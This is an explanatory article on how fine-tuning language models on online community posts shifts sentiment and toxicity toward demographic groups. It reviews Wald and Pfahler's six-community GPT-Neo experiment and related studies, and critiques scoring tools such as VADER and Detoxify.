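# Sentiment and toxicity bias in language models fine-tuned on social media data

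## How models learn a community's tone, and how sentiment and toxicity are scored

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. Anyone with access to the model can then train it further on a smaller body of text, a step called fine-tuning. If that text consists of one online community's posts, the model takes on the community's vocabulary, subjects and tone. It may also start to write more negatively or abusively about some groups of people than about others. Researchers call this sentiment bias or toxicity bias, after the two kinds of automatic score they usually use to look for it.

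People who train chatbots on forum posts to get a conversational style want to know what else the models pick up. Some researchers want the bias because it lets them study the forum. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of one small model on the posts of six communities to compare the communities' attitudes.

### From next-word prediction to a community's tone

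A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually comes next a little more likely at that point. This lowers the sum, over the whole text, of −log p(next token | everything before it). A token that had a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, while one that had a probability of 0.2 adds 1.6, so the worst predictions add the most.

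Suppose a model, given the words "The cyclists in this town are", assigns a probability of 0.02 to "friendly" and 0.001 to "menaces". Someone then fine-tunes it on a local forum where people have argued about cycle lanes for years. Each complaint about cyclists raises the probability of words like "menaces" after a mention of cyclists, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, other continuations become less likely. Fine-tuning doesn't distinguish facts about cyclists from grudges against them, because it fits the model to regularities in the wording, whatever their source.

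Fine-tuning also affects how the model continues sentences that the forum never contained, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If people on a forum swear about everything, the model becomes more likely to swear about any subject, including cyclists. Training on a forum that is civil except on one subject may leave the model's general tone alone and change only what it writes after a particular name. Fine-tuning may also amplify a bias from the original training data that the new posts do not share, provided they touch on the same topic, as Wald and Pfahler point out.

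Fine-tuning comes in several forms. In continued pretraining, the simplest, the model keeps learning to predict the next token in raw text, with no instructions or answers marked. In instruction tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. Most chatbots have been instruction-tuned, and usually also trained to avoid abusive output. A base model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning under study, can therefore already be instruction-tuned. If it is, fine-tuning on rough forum posts may work against its earlier training to be polite.

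LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can do either kind of training with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. For a large grid of weights W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where A and B are two thin grids whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 64 (the shorter dimension of A and B) has about 524,000 adjustable numbers, roughly 3% of the 16.8 million in W.

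Very little text is enough to change a model's style. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuned four instruction-following models on either 800 or 2,000 tweets, at a cost of between 3 cents and $26 each. They used rank-64 adapters for two of Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's online service, whose exact method is not public, for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They then compared machine-written tweets with human ones on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every machine-written tweet scored higher than every human one on a given feature. GPT-4o's score for emojis fell from 0.92 before fine-tuning to 0.05 after it, and its score for length fell from 0.60 to 0.08. Its score for offensive words, which had been slightly rarer than in human tweets, moved from −0.11 to 0.02. GPT-4o overused hashtags before fine-tuning and underused them by about as much afterward.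 These results concern style and do not show whether the offensive words were aimed at some groups more than others.

### Where social media text enters training

Platforms now sell their users' posts. Many data sets in this field come from the discussion site Reddit, which earns most of its money from advertising but also licenses its data to AI developers. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported a 21% fall in the company's share price, its worst ever, after an earnings report with no new licensing agreements. Sales had risen 61% in the same quarter, so investors evidently cared a good deal about the licences.

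It is much harder to find out which posts end up in which commercial model. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a summary may reveal where a data set came from and when it was collected, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is challenging the law in court. A judge refused to block enforcement against xAI, and in November 2026 the company asked a federal appeals court to reverse that decision. The appeals court had not published a ruling by November 28.

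Researchers are more open about their data. For example, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes a project to generate replies that push back against toxic comments. Part of the training used about 5,000 pairs of comments and replies from five busy political forums on Reddit. The researchers warn in the appendix that such data may expose the model to toxic or confrontational language and so introduce "undesirable stylistic patterns" into the replies. To gauge the risk, they ran a toxicity classifier over their training sets.

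Developers of large models have also used toxicity classifiers to remove text before training. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study one such classifier and found 29 that used it to filter training text. The model cannot learn from text that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic and removes at this stage.

### Unequal portrayal

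The bias discussed here is representational. Wald and Pfahler count a model as biased in this sense if the text it generates "does not represent comparable groups equally". Text about burglars will be more negative than text about nurses, but this isn't bias because the two groups aren't comparable. Researchers usually compare groups within one category, such as women and men, Muslims and Christians, or Black people and white people.

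A model shows representational bias when it writes sneering stories about a group, even if nobody loses a job over them. This differs from unequal allocation, where a system distributes goods such as jobs, loans or housing unfairly, for example by ranking job applicants from that group lower. Sneering portrayals may well contribute to unfair decisions later, but a score given to generated text does not measure that effect.

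It does not measure every aspect of portrayal either. The stereotype that Asian Americans are good at mathematics uses positive language, so a test that checks only for negative language will not flag it.

### What a sentiment score measures

VADER, a free sentiment tool common in research on social media, scores a sentence by looking up its words in a list. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) compiled the list by asking ten people to rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They kept the roughly 7,500 entries whose average rating was not zero and on which the ten raters did not differ too widely. "Good" has a value of 1.9 and "horrible" has −2.5, so VADER would score a sentence such as "The nurses had a horrible week" as negative.

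VADER adjusts the values in a text by rules for features such as negation, capital letters, exclamation marks and words like "very", then adds them up. It scales the sum x to between −1 and 1 with a formula that, in the code of the Python language-processing library NLTK, is x / √(x² + 15). In the sentence about the nurses only "horrible" counts, so the score is −2.5 / √(6.25 + 15), or about −0.54. "At least it isn't a horrible book" scores +0.43 because the negation rule reverses the sign of "horrible". PyPI's *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis* sets out the usual convention that scores of 0.05 and above are positive, scores of −0.05 and below are negative, and anything in between is neutral.

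Hutto and Gilbert designed the tool to judge how positive a text's wording is, and it does this well on tweets. They found that its scores correlated with the average judgment of 20 people at 0.881, about as closely as a single person's ratings did (0.888). But negative wording isn't necessarily hostile. The sentence about the nurses is negative because their week was bad, and a reader would more likely take it as sympathy than as hostility.

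### What a toxicity score measures

The makers of toxicity classifiers collect comments, pay people to label them, and train a model to predict the labels from the text. Detoxify, from the content-moderation company Unitary, is the most used open toxicity classifier. Hanu's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* describes three versions, trained on comments from Wikipedia and from Civil Comments, a commenting service for websites. Up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be somewhat likely to make a person leave the discussion. Detoxify gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, with further scores for insults, threats, obscenity and abuse of people for the group they belong to, which one version labels "identity attack".

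The older and more influential tool is Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity in nearly the same words as Detoxify, because Detoxify's training data came from Jigsaw's public competitions. Perspective's scores also run from 0 to 1, but their meaning is disputed. In documentation quoted by a GitHub user, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this kind of reading. They write that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, so a score reflects the classifier's confidence under that artificial split, not severity or agreement among readers. On their account, a text with a score of 0.8 is not twice as toxic as one with 0.4.

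Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rerun the many published studies that relied on it, but Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts so that some comparison remains possible.

Sentiment and toxicity often move together, but either can occur without the other. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, an article by Detoxify's makers, gives a neat pair of examples. "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a toxicity score of 99.7%. Without the word "stupid" the sentence is still a complaint, yet its score drops to 0.05%. (The first score is also plainly a mistake, given that the only victim is an essay.)

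The opposite case appeared in a text that Wald and Pfahler generated, which applied a slur for disabled people to women and suggested that a man might help a woman understand. Detoxify scored it 0.826 for toxicity, while VADER gave it a clearly positive sentiment score of +0.649. This is probably because VADER's word list counts "like" and "help" as positive and has no entry for the plural form of the slur used there. A study that relied on sentiment alone would have counted the text as positive toward women.

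### Level and gap

To test a model for bias, researchers give it many prompts that differ only in the group they name, such as "What do you think about ___?", and let it answer each one many times. They score every answer and take the average for each group. Two quantities follow from those averages. The level is the model's average score over all the groups tested, and the gap is the difference between its averages for two comparable groups. Here are two imaginary models with their average toxicity scores:

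| Model | Northerners | Southerners | Level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foul-mouthed | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Polite | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The more toxic model often produces offensive text about both Northerners and Southerners, at nearly equal rates. The less toxic model rarely does, but most of its offensive text is about Southerners. Choosing a model by its overall level of toxicity would favor the less toxic one and miss this inequality. If the gap between the groups were the only measure, the more toxic model would look better, even though it is worse for both groups.

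The same thing happens with real models. The base model that Wald and Pfahler started from, GPT-Neo, had the highest average sentiment of the seven models they compared, and also the widest gap between rich and poor people: 0.427 against 0.007. (Some of that gap may come from VADER itself, since "poor" counts as a negative word.)

Under their formal definition, a model is biased whenever the average scores for two groups differ. That includes nearly every model, because averages over randomly generated texts almost never match exactly. A gap is meaningful only if it is larger than chance would produce and large enough to matter to a reader.

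### Described, posting and judging

Bias can vary with three populations that are easy to confuse: the people described in the generated text, the people whose posts were used for training, and the people who judge the output, either directly or through a classifier trained on their labels. A gap is always between groups of people described in the text. Comparing a model trained on a Christian forum with one trained on a Muslim forum changes who wrote the posts, while the people described can stay the same.

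The judges are the easiest part of scoring to overlook, because a classifier's score is only a number. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) argue in *ModelCitizens* that perceptions of toxicity depend on community norms and lived experience, and that merging all raters' labels into one verdict, as is usual, erases the differences. Their example is reclaimed language, slurs that members of the targeted group now use among themselves. They had raters with different identities make 40,000 judgments of 6,800 social media posts, about six per post.

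Judges can also influence what a model writes if developers train it on the judges' feedback. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on women's feedback with models fine-tuned on men's. The models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity on average (p = 0.002).

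## One model fine-tuned on six online communities

Wald and Pfahler fine-tuned several copies of one language model, each on posts from a different online community, and asked them all the same questions. This is the most direct way to find out how a community's posts change a model. They used GPT-Neo 1.3B, a free model from the research group EleutherAI. It has 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody had trained it to follow instructions or avoid abuse. It is therefore a poor stand-in for a modern chatbot, but there is no safety training to interfere with the effects of the posts.

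### Six corpora and 93,100 replies

Each copy of the model learned from between 1.5 and 2.8 million pairs, made up of a post and one comment on it.

| Community model | Posts used for fine-tuning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WallStreetBets | A Reddit forum on stock and option trading, December 2020 to February 2021 | 1,946,825 |
| Cryptocurrency | Several Reddit forums on cryptocurrency, August 2021 | 1,491,535 |
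| COVID | Posts and comments from all over Reddit that mention Covid-19 | 2,814,066 |
| NoNewNormal | A Reddit forum opposed to pandemic restrictions, which Reddit later banned | 1,993,821 |
| Ummah | A Muslim forum | 1,910,566 |
| ChristianChat | A Christian forum | 2,448,010 |

The people in the COVID corpus share a keyword, but many would have disagreed with each other about the pandemic, so they are not really a community. The two religious corpora come from an earlier study of conservative forums, so they don't represent Muslims or Christians in general.

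Wald's 2022 bachelor's thesis, on which Wald and Pfahler's paper is based, describes the training procedure in more detail. A special marker separated each post from its comment so that the model would learn to treat a prompt as a post and write a reply. Wald cut every pair off at 128 tokens, so a long post could leave little room for the comment. Wald trained each model on its corpus for two passes. In trials with more passes, the models tended to ignore the prompt and write about their forum's usual subjects, which would have made it impossible to test what they wrote about particular groups.

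The prompts came from six templates, with XYZ standing for the name of a group:

- I am (a) XYZ.
- My friends are XYZ.
- What do you think about XYZ?
- What is your opinion on XYZ?
- How would you describe XYZ?
- How do/does (a) XYZ earn money?

The labels covered 15 groups in five categories: women, men and transgender people; Asian, Black and white people; asexual, bisexual, heterosexual and homosexual people; Christians, Jewish people and Muslims; and poor and rich people. Each group had several labels, such as "girls", "female" and "she" for women. Wald kept only labels that occur in all six corpora. Combining these with the templates gave 266 grammatical prompts. The base model and the six community models each answered every prompt 50 times, giving 13,300 replies per model and 93,100 in total.

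VADER then scored each reply for sentiment, and a version of Detoxify called toxic-bert scored it for toxicity. If a model m wrote n replies r₁, …, rₙ to the prompts about a group d, its two averages for that group are:

mean sentiment(m, d) = (1/n) × [VADER(r₁) + … + VADER(rₙ)]

mean toxicity(m, d) = (1/n) × [Detoxify(r₁) + … + Detoxify(rₙ)]

With 15 groups, n is about 890 on average, though it is smaller for groups with few labels. The results are 105 averages of each kind, one for each pairing of model and group.

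### More toxic models with smaller gaps

Fine-tuning mostly made the model more negative and more abusive. The base model had the highest sentiment of the seven, and only ChristianChat kept toxicity about as low. Wald attributes this to EleutherAI having trained GPT-Neo on texts drawn largely from academic sources, which contain less abuse than forums. WallStreetBets was at the other extreme. Its highest average sentiment for any group was about equal to Cryptocurrency's lowest, and it produced 18 of the 20 most toxic replies in the experiment. Almost every text it produced contained abusive words or mentioned banning somebody from Reddit.

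In all six models, the gap between rich and poor people moved in the opposite direction to toxicity, although one might expect gaps between groups to grow as models become more toxic. The table gives this gap, calculated from Wald and Pfahler's averages, next to the direction of the change in toxicity.

| Model | Sentiment gap, rich minus poor | Change from base | Toxicity compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
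| Base (GPT-Neo) | 0.420 | | |
| COVID | 0.265 | −0.155 | Higher |
| WallStreetBets | 0.175 | −0.245 | Highest of all |
| NoNewNormal | 0.174 | −0.246 | Higher |
| ChristianChat | 0.129 | −0.291 | About the same |
| Ummah | 0.115 | −0.305 | Higher |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.086 | −0.334 | Higher |

In the Cryptocurrency model, the gap between rich and poor people shrank both because the average for rich people fell from 0.427 to 0.257 and because the average for poor people rose from 0.007 to 0.171. The pattern was similar in the ChristianChat model, where the average for poor people rose by about 0.20 and the average for rich people fell by about 0.09.

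In the WallStreetBets model, the average scores fell for both rich people (to 0.156) and poor people (to −0.019). The gap between them shrank by more than half only because the score for rich people fell more. Both averages also fell in the COVID model, to 0.177 and −0.088, and the gap narrowed for the same reason. The gap alone would therefore give the false impression that fine-tuning on two months of WallStreetBets posts had removed most of the model's bias against the poor.

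### Christians and Muslims

Two of the corpora came from religious forums, so an effect of the community should be easiest to see in the religion gap. Here are the averages for the models fine-tuned on those two corpora, the base model, and the two community models that produced the most abusive language.

| Model | Christians | Muslims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (GPT-Neo) | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
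| ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.080 | 0.236 |
| Ummah | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.119 | −0.018 | 0.137 |
| WallStreetBets | −0.059 | −0.066 | 0.007 |

ChristianChat's gap is 0.106 wider than the base model's, mostly because the average for replies about Muslims dropped by 0.090. The average for Christians hardly moved. The model's overall tone stayed close to the base model's, so a general increase in rudeness can't explain the drop. One reply described Islam as extremely violent and its founder as a murderer. VADER scored that reply −0.983, close to the bottom of the scale.

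The Ummah model's gap narrowed to 0.031 because it wrote less positively about Christians. Its average for Muslims also fell slightly. Christians still scored a little higher, even though the model was trained on a Muslim forum. Fine-tuning may not have removed all of the base model's gap. Members of a religious forum may also spend a lot of time discussing their own religion's prohibitions and punishments, which takes negative words. The averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

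A model can seem fair or unfair about religion depending on which two religions one compares. For the model fine-tuned on WallStreetBets, the two averages in this table are both negative and differ by only 0.007. But its average for Jewish people was +0.078, which is 0.144 above its average for Muslims.

Wald and Pfahler give no confidence intervals, so a gap of 0.007 could be due to chance. They also compared matched prompts that called the same people either "Jewish" or "Jews" (or "a Jew"). Replies to the adjective scored 0.020 higher on sentiment and 0.015 lower on toxicity. They take this as support for the theory that nouns strengthen stereotypes, which may be right. But it is also a reason for caution, because changing the label for a single group can shift the average by more than the difference between Christians and Muslims in WallStreetBets.

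### Claims that go beyond the averages

Wald and Pfahler conclude that all the models, including the base model, are negatively biased against poor, Muslim, Black and homosexual people. The sentiment scores support this for poor people, whatever the cause of those scores, but the claim is too broad for the other groups. The Cryptocurrency model's sentiment scores were nearly equal across the four sexual orientations and showed no clear disadvantage for Black people. In NoNewNormal, Muslims scored below Christians but slightly above Jewish people, who scored −0.028.

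Two of the statements about Asian people can't both be true of the same averages. According to one, Asian people had the highest sentiment of the three racial groups in every model. According to the other, NoNewNormal was the only model with an anti-Asian bias.

The racial categories also mix race with nationality and region. The labels for white people included "American" and "European", those for Black people included "African", and those for Asian people included "Chinese" and "Indian". A gap between Asian and white people is therefore partly a gap between Chinese people and Americans, who are likely to come up in quite different arguments in a forum about the pandemic.

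Three more claims fail when one checks them against the numbers:

- Toxicity was supposedly highest for Jewish people among the religious groups. That holds in only three of the seven models. (The thesis puts it more carefully: general toxicity was similarly high for Jewish people and Muslims, while the separate score for identity attacks was highest for Jewish people.)
- The COVID model was supposedly the only one biased against men. It did give men a negative average, −0.057. But the base model put men further behind women than the COVID model did.
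- The finance models were supposedly less biased against the poor. This is true of Cryptocurrency, which had the smallest gap of all. WallStreetBets had a wider gap than either religious forum, and it beat the base model only in the sense that every community model did.

Most of these mistakes seem to come from confusing a group's average sentiment with the difference in sentiment between groups. The COVID model wrote negatively about men because it wrote negatively about most people. Wald and Pfahler define bias as a difference between comparable groups, so a low average for one group isn't enough to establish it.

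### When a reply repeats the prompt

Like people, models trained on people's answers tend to reuse the words of a question when answering it. For example, when asked how asexual people earn money, the base model began its reply with "Asexual people". This is a problem only if the label itself affects the score that the scoring tool gives.

VADER's word list gives "poor" a negative value and "rich" a positive one, so the names of these two groups affect the sentiment scores. VADER counts "poor" as negative even when the word appears only because the prompt was about poor people.

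A rough calculation shows how much repeating a group's label could affect the sentiment gap. Suppose "poor" is worth −2 and "rich" +2, and that a reply contains no other word with a value. The scaling formula x / √(x² + 15) then gives the reply about the poor −0.46 and the reply about the rich +0.46, a difference of 0.92, even though neither reply expresses an attitude. If 46% of the replies about each group repeated the label and every reply was otherwise neutral, the gap would be 0.42, equal to the base model's entire gap.

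In practice, the penalty would vary from prompt to prompt, because the labels for poor people also included "unemployed", "homeless" and "beggar", and those for rich people included "millionaire". The experiment kept the models from repeating any run of three words, but they could still repeat "poor" or "poor people". Wald and Pfahler recognize the problem, and the thesis discusses it at some length, but they do not report how many replies repeated the label or what the gap would be without the repetition.

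Detoxify's scores are a partial check on the sentiment gap, and they suggest it is less likely to reflect contempt. Toxicity was nearly the same for poor and rich people in these models, whereas one would expect contempt for the poor to produce more insults in the replies about them. Sympathetic people also use negative words to describe hardships such as poverty. In one reply, the COVID model called poor people "the real victims" of the pandemic. VADER's sentiment score can't show whether such a sentence is sympathetic or hostile. The template about earning money also makes a sad answer very likely when "homeless people" fills the slot.

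The echo also affects toxicity scores. Wald reports that the classifier rates the word "gay" as severely toxic. Text about homosexual people had the highest average toxicity of the 15 groups in all seven models, reaching 0.506 in the WallStreetBets model. Some of that surely reflects real hostility, given what the models generated, but polite text that repeated "gay people" would also have received a high score. An ambiguous label can distort an average in the other direction. One of the labels for bisexual people was "bi", and Wald suspects that the models sometimes processed it in a different sense, which might explain the surprisingly positive sentiment scores for that group.

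Although every model received the same labels, the echo cancels out in a comparison between models only if they all repeat the labels equally often, and there is no particular reason to expect that. WallStreetBets, for example, often insulted the questioner in its replies, which left less room for repeating the question. Some of the fall in the rich–poor gap, from 0.420 in the base model to 0.086 in Cryptocurrency, could therefore reflect a change in how often the model repeats a word rather than in what it writes about the poor.

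### Abuse with the wrong target, hostility in calm words

A reply's whole toxicity score counts toward the average for the group named in the prompt, even when the reply mainly attacks someone else. One WallStreetBets reply to a question asking for an opinion on asexual people swore at the questioner, called them ugly and disgusting, and offered no view of asexual people. Its score of 0.998 still went into the average for asexual people. A NoNewNormal reply to a question about transgender people scored 0.504, though its main target was the church, which it accused of covering up child abuse.

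Detoxify also gives low toxicity scores to harmful text, which is a more worrying error. When asked about homosexuals, the Ummah model replied that the punishment was stoning to death, adding that this might be a misreading. Detoxify scored this reply at 0.041, evidently because it contains no insults or swear words. By this measure, a forum whose members calmly discuss executing people will appear far less toxic than one whose members call each other idiots.

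Wald also read the Cryptocurrency model's 50 replies to "What do you think about girls?". This model had one of the highest average sentiments for women. About a third of the replies discussed how attractive girls are, and others debated whether girls were interested in cryptocurrency or capable of understanding it. One said that girls were too stupid to invest. Compliments about looks count as positive sentiment, so none of this was apparent from the average. Wald concludes that the model may have absorbed some implicit sexism. This is plausible, but there was no matching set of replies about boys to show whether the model would have discussed their looks too.

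Reading the replies also showed that those about transgender and asexual people mentioned mental illness unusually often, which neither score could have detected. The base model did this too. Its reply about how asexual people earn money speculated about mental illness and "the wrong personality", so at least some of the association existed before the model was fine-tuned on forum posts.

### What came from the posts

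All six community models started from the same weights, went through the same training procedure and answered the same prompts, so any wide difference between two of them almost certainly comes from the corpora. The best example is the religion gap, which is 0.236 in ChristianChat and 0.031 in Ummah. Both models used the same labels and reply format, so these cannot explain the difference.

The difference may come from something other than the communities' attitudes, since the corpora also differ in subject, period and style. As Wald notes, people who discuss Covid-19 will mention symptoms and deaths, and this alone lowers sentiment. The model was also trained only once on each corpus. Repeating a run with the posts in a different order would have changed the averages somewhat, but we don't know by how much. Wald writes that the differences in bias "must be attributed" to the data sets because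 nothing else varied. This is reasonable for the large differences but too strong for the small ones.

Comparisons with the base model are less reliable because the prompt format changed along with the training data. GPT-Neo, the base model, had not been trained on the marker that separates a post from its reply, so Wald left it out of that model's prompts. The base model therefore continued the prompt as running text, while the community models replied to it. A continuation of "I am a Muslim." is likely to be in the speaker's own voice, while a reply is someone else's reaction. Some of the difference between the base and community models may come from the prompt format rather than the posts.

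The experiment also can't show that all of a model's bias comes from its corpus. ChristianChat's gap between Christians and Muslims was 0.236, but the base model already had a gap of 0.130. The increase of 0.106 is a better estimate of the forum's contribution, but it isn't exact, because training might have erased part of the old gap and put a new one in its place. Wald and Pfahler concede that they cannot fully separate learned bias from inherited bias. The rich–poor gap was widest before fine-tuning, so it would be unreasonable to blame the forums for it.

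The study's biggest gap is the lack of a control corpus of general forum posts of the same size, which would show what training on any such text does to the model. A more recent experiment suggests that such a control matters a great deal. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for IBM's Granite 4.1 3B on comments from 112 Reddit forums about city life and well-being. They sorted the users into communities in five ways and trained one adapter for each way. They compared the distribution of VADER scores in the generated replies with that in real comments, using a distance measure that is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

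The distance was 0.30 for the unmodified model and between 0.07 and 0.11 for the five community adapters. Ghaffari and colleagues also trained an adapter on all the communities pooled, without community labels, and its distance was 0.09. Most of the improvement in sentiment therefore came from learning Reddit's general style, and training on a particular community added little. They did not test how the models wrote about different demographic groups. Still, the general drop in sentiment in Wald and Pfahler's models may also be due more to the move from academic prose to forum posts than to anything specific to a community such as cryptocurrency traders.

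### Larger models and other communities

The study closest to Wald and Pfahler's in design used a model ten times as large. Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023), in *OpinionGPT*, trained eleven adapters for Meta's Llama 2 13B on 13 Reddit forums with names like AskAGerman and AskConservatives, where anyone may ask a question but only members of the group are supposed to answer. The training answers were the ones with the most votes, so the adapters learned from what each forum's readers liked best. To test them, Haller and colleagues had each adapter complete the openings of Wikipedia passages about people of different genders and races. They scored the results for regard, which measures how well a text portrays the person in it. (Wald recommends the same measure as a replacement for sentiment, since a text about a kind person's death is sad without being unkind.)

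All eleven adapters portrayed women positively more often than men, by 3 to 10.5 percentage points. All eleven also portrayed Black people negatively more often than Asian people, which resembles the lower sentiment for Black people in nearly all of Wald and Pfahler's models. Because both gaps appear in the adapters for Germans, teenagers, liberals and conservatives alike, their most likely source is something the adapters share, such as Llama 2 itself, the Wikipedia passages or the classifier. Haller and colleagues do not report scores for Llama 2 without an adapter, so it is unclear which.

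The adapter trained on liberals' answers had the highest share of negative portrayals for four of the five gender and race groups tested. This mostly reflects more negativity overall rather than a larger gap between groups. The liberal adapter portrayed Black people negatively in 16.9% of completions and Europeans in 14.2%, a gap of 2.7 points. For the adapter trained on AskMen, the shares were 12.4% and 9.8%, a gap of 2.6 points.

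Unlike these two experiments, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) repeats the comparison across several base models, using twelve from three families: GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ (an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM). The researchers fine-tuned the models on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. Each model completed about 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", rather than with the name of a demographic group, and a classifier labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Because "we" and "they" are neutral words, repeating them does not skew the score the way repeating "poor" does.

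Before fine-tuning, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.86 times as high for "We are" as for "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 1.82 times as high for "They are". After fine-tuning, these ratios were 4.61 and 6.50. Both rose in every model, including the BLOOMZ models, which had shown no significant hostility toward "them" beforehand. The estimates pool results from all twelve models and adjust for sentence length and how repetitive the wording was.

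Sentences about both "us" and "them" became less positive after fine-tuning, much as in Wald and Pfahler's experiment, but with partisan tweets the gap between the two also grew. This is probably because of what the posts were about. Partisan tweets are largely about "us" and "them", and one of the fine-tuned GPT-2 models completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". People on WallStreetBets were rude about nearly everything, and the model fine-tuned on their posts became less positive, on average, about both rich and poor people.

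## Checks of community models against surveys and real posts

ChristianChat wrote more negatively about Muslims than its base model did, but that doesn't show what the forum's members think of Muslims. A community model can exaggerate its community's attitudes, keep attitudes from its earlier training, or repeat the views of a few people who post constantly. Researchers have looked for such errors by comparing generated text with surveys and with the community's real posts.

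### Which party likes whom

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, ran the survey check that several later studies build on. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, on 4.7 million tweets by Democrats and another on 4.7 million by Republicans. A user counted as a Democrat if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as a Republican if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones.

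For the survey, the American National Election Studies, an academic project that polls US voters, asked 3,080 adults in April 2020 to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 (unfavorable) to 100 (favorable). The groups included Black people, transgender people, feminists and labor unions. Jiang and colleagues used only tweets from before the survey and turned each of the 30 names into four prompts: the name alone, the name followed by "is" or "are", and that phrase followed by "a" or by "the". Each model completed each prompt 1,000 times. A classifier trained on tweets scored every completion as −1, 0 or 1, and the researchers used the average as the measure of the party's attitude. A prediction was correct if the model with the higher average belonged to the party whose members gave the higher rating.

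With the prompts ending in "the", the models correctly predicted the warmer party for 97.3% of the items. Jiang and colleagues also tried a much simpler method with no language model. They searched each party's tweets for the name, scored the matching tweets with the same classifier and averaged the scores. This method was right for 93.3% of the items.

On a list of 30, 93.3% means 28 correct answers. The 97.3% is an average over five runs, and the reported spread is possible only if four runs got 29 right and one got all 30. The fine-tuned models were therefore ahead by about one item. They tended to get "white people" wrong, while direct scoring got "illegal immigrants" and "big business" wrong.

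The test was also fairly easy. Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 items, so always guessing "Democrats" would score 70%. Seventeen items were either the two parties or public figures associated with one of them, and anyone who knew those associations could get them all right. GPT-3 Curie, a larger general-purpose model that Jiang and colleagues did not fine-tune, needed only an opening such as "As a Democrat, I think", and its best prompt matched direct scoring.

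### How much depends on the prompt and the scoring tool

The best result came from one of four prompts, and the prompt with the name alone scored lowest, at 84.7%. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues repeated the scoring with VADER, the word-list tool. The table shows the percentage of items each method got right.

| Method | Tweet classifier | VADER |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models, name alone | 84.7 | 92.0 |
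| Fine-tuned models, name + "is/are" | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Fine-tuned models, name + "is/are a" | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Fine-tuned models, name + "is/are the" | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| Direct scoring, surname or short name | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Direct scoring, full name | 86.7 | 76.7 |

With VADER, the fine-tuned models do no better than direct scoring, and the wording of the prompt hardly matters. Jiang and colleagues point out that a completion such as "big business is the future" expresses approval without using any positive words, so VADER doesn't detect it. This may well explain why the longest prompt did worse with VADER, but it can't explain why the shortest, the name alone, did better. That prompt often produced fragments, such as the name followed by question marks, and VADER may have helped by giving most of these a score of zero.

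The sensitivity to wording comes from the prompt and the classifier together. Jiang and colleagues could identify the best combination because they had the survey answers. For a community that nobody has surveyed, a researcher would have to guess which combination works best.

### Scoring the posts directly

If averaging the real tweets works nearly as well, the model may add little. The strongest evidence against it is how often its output repeats the training data. Jiang and colleagues checked the completions of the prompts ending in "the" and found 64.9% of the Republican model's and 69.6% of the Democratic model's in the training tweets. They had trained the models on those tweets for ten passes, and they recommend fewer passes to anyone who wants less repetition. Scoring a copied tweet amounts to scoring the original, with less control over which tweets are counted and how often.

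Direct scoring has its own problems. Someone has to choose the keywords, and searching for full names reduced its correct answers by two to five, depending on the scoring tool. Surnames find more tweets, but "Thomas" also matches people other than Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas. Some groups are rarely mentioned. The phrase "Hispanic people" appeared in 28 Democratic tweets and 21 Republican ones, and "transgender people" appeared in 165 Democratic tweets and 38 Republican ones. One angry person can greatly change an average over 21 tweets. A model, by contrast, can also draw on posts that discuss the same group in other words.

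In *Polling Latent Opinions*, Feldman, Foulds and colleagues (2022) compared model-generated restaurant reviews with real ones from Yelp. They removed every review containing the phrase "vegetarian options", fine-tuned GPT-2 models on the rest, and had the models write reviews that began with phrases like "some vegetarian options". Of the generated reviews, 37.6% were positive, compared with 40.3% of the 97 real reviews used as the reference. The models' estimate of the sentiment split had an error of 3.9%, compared with an average of 20% for random samples of eight real reviews.

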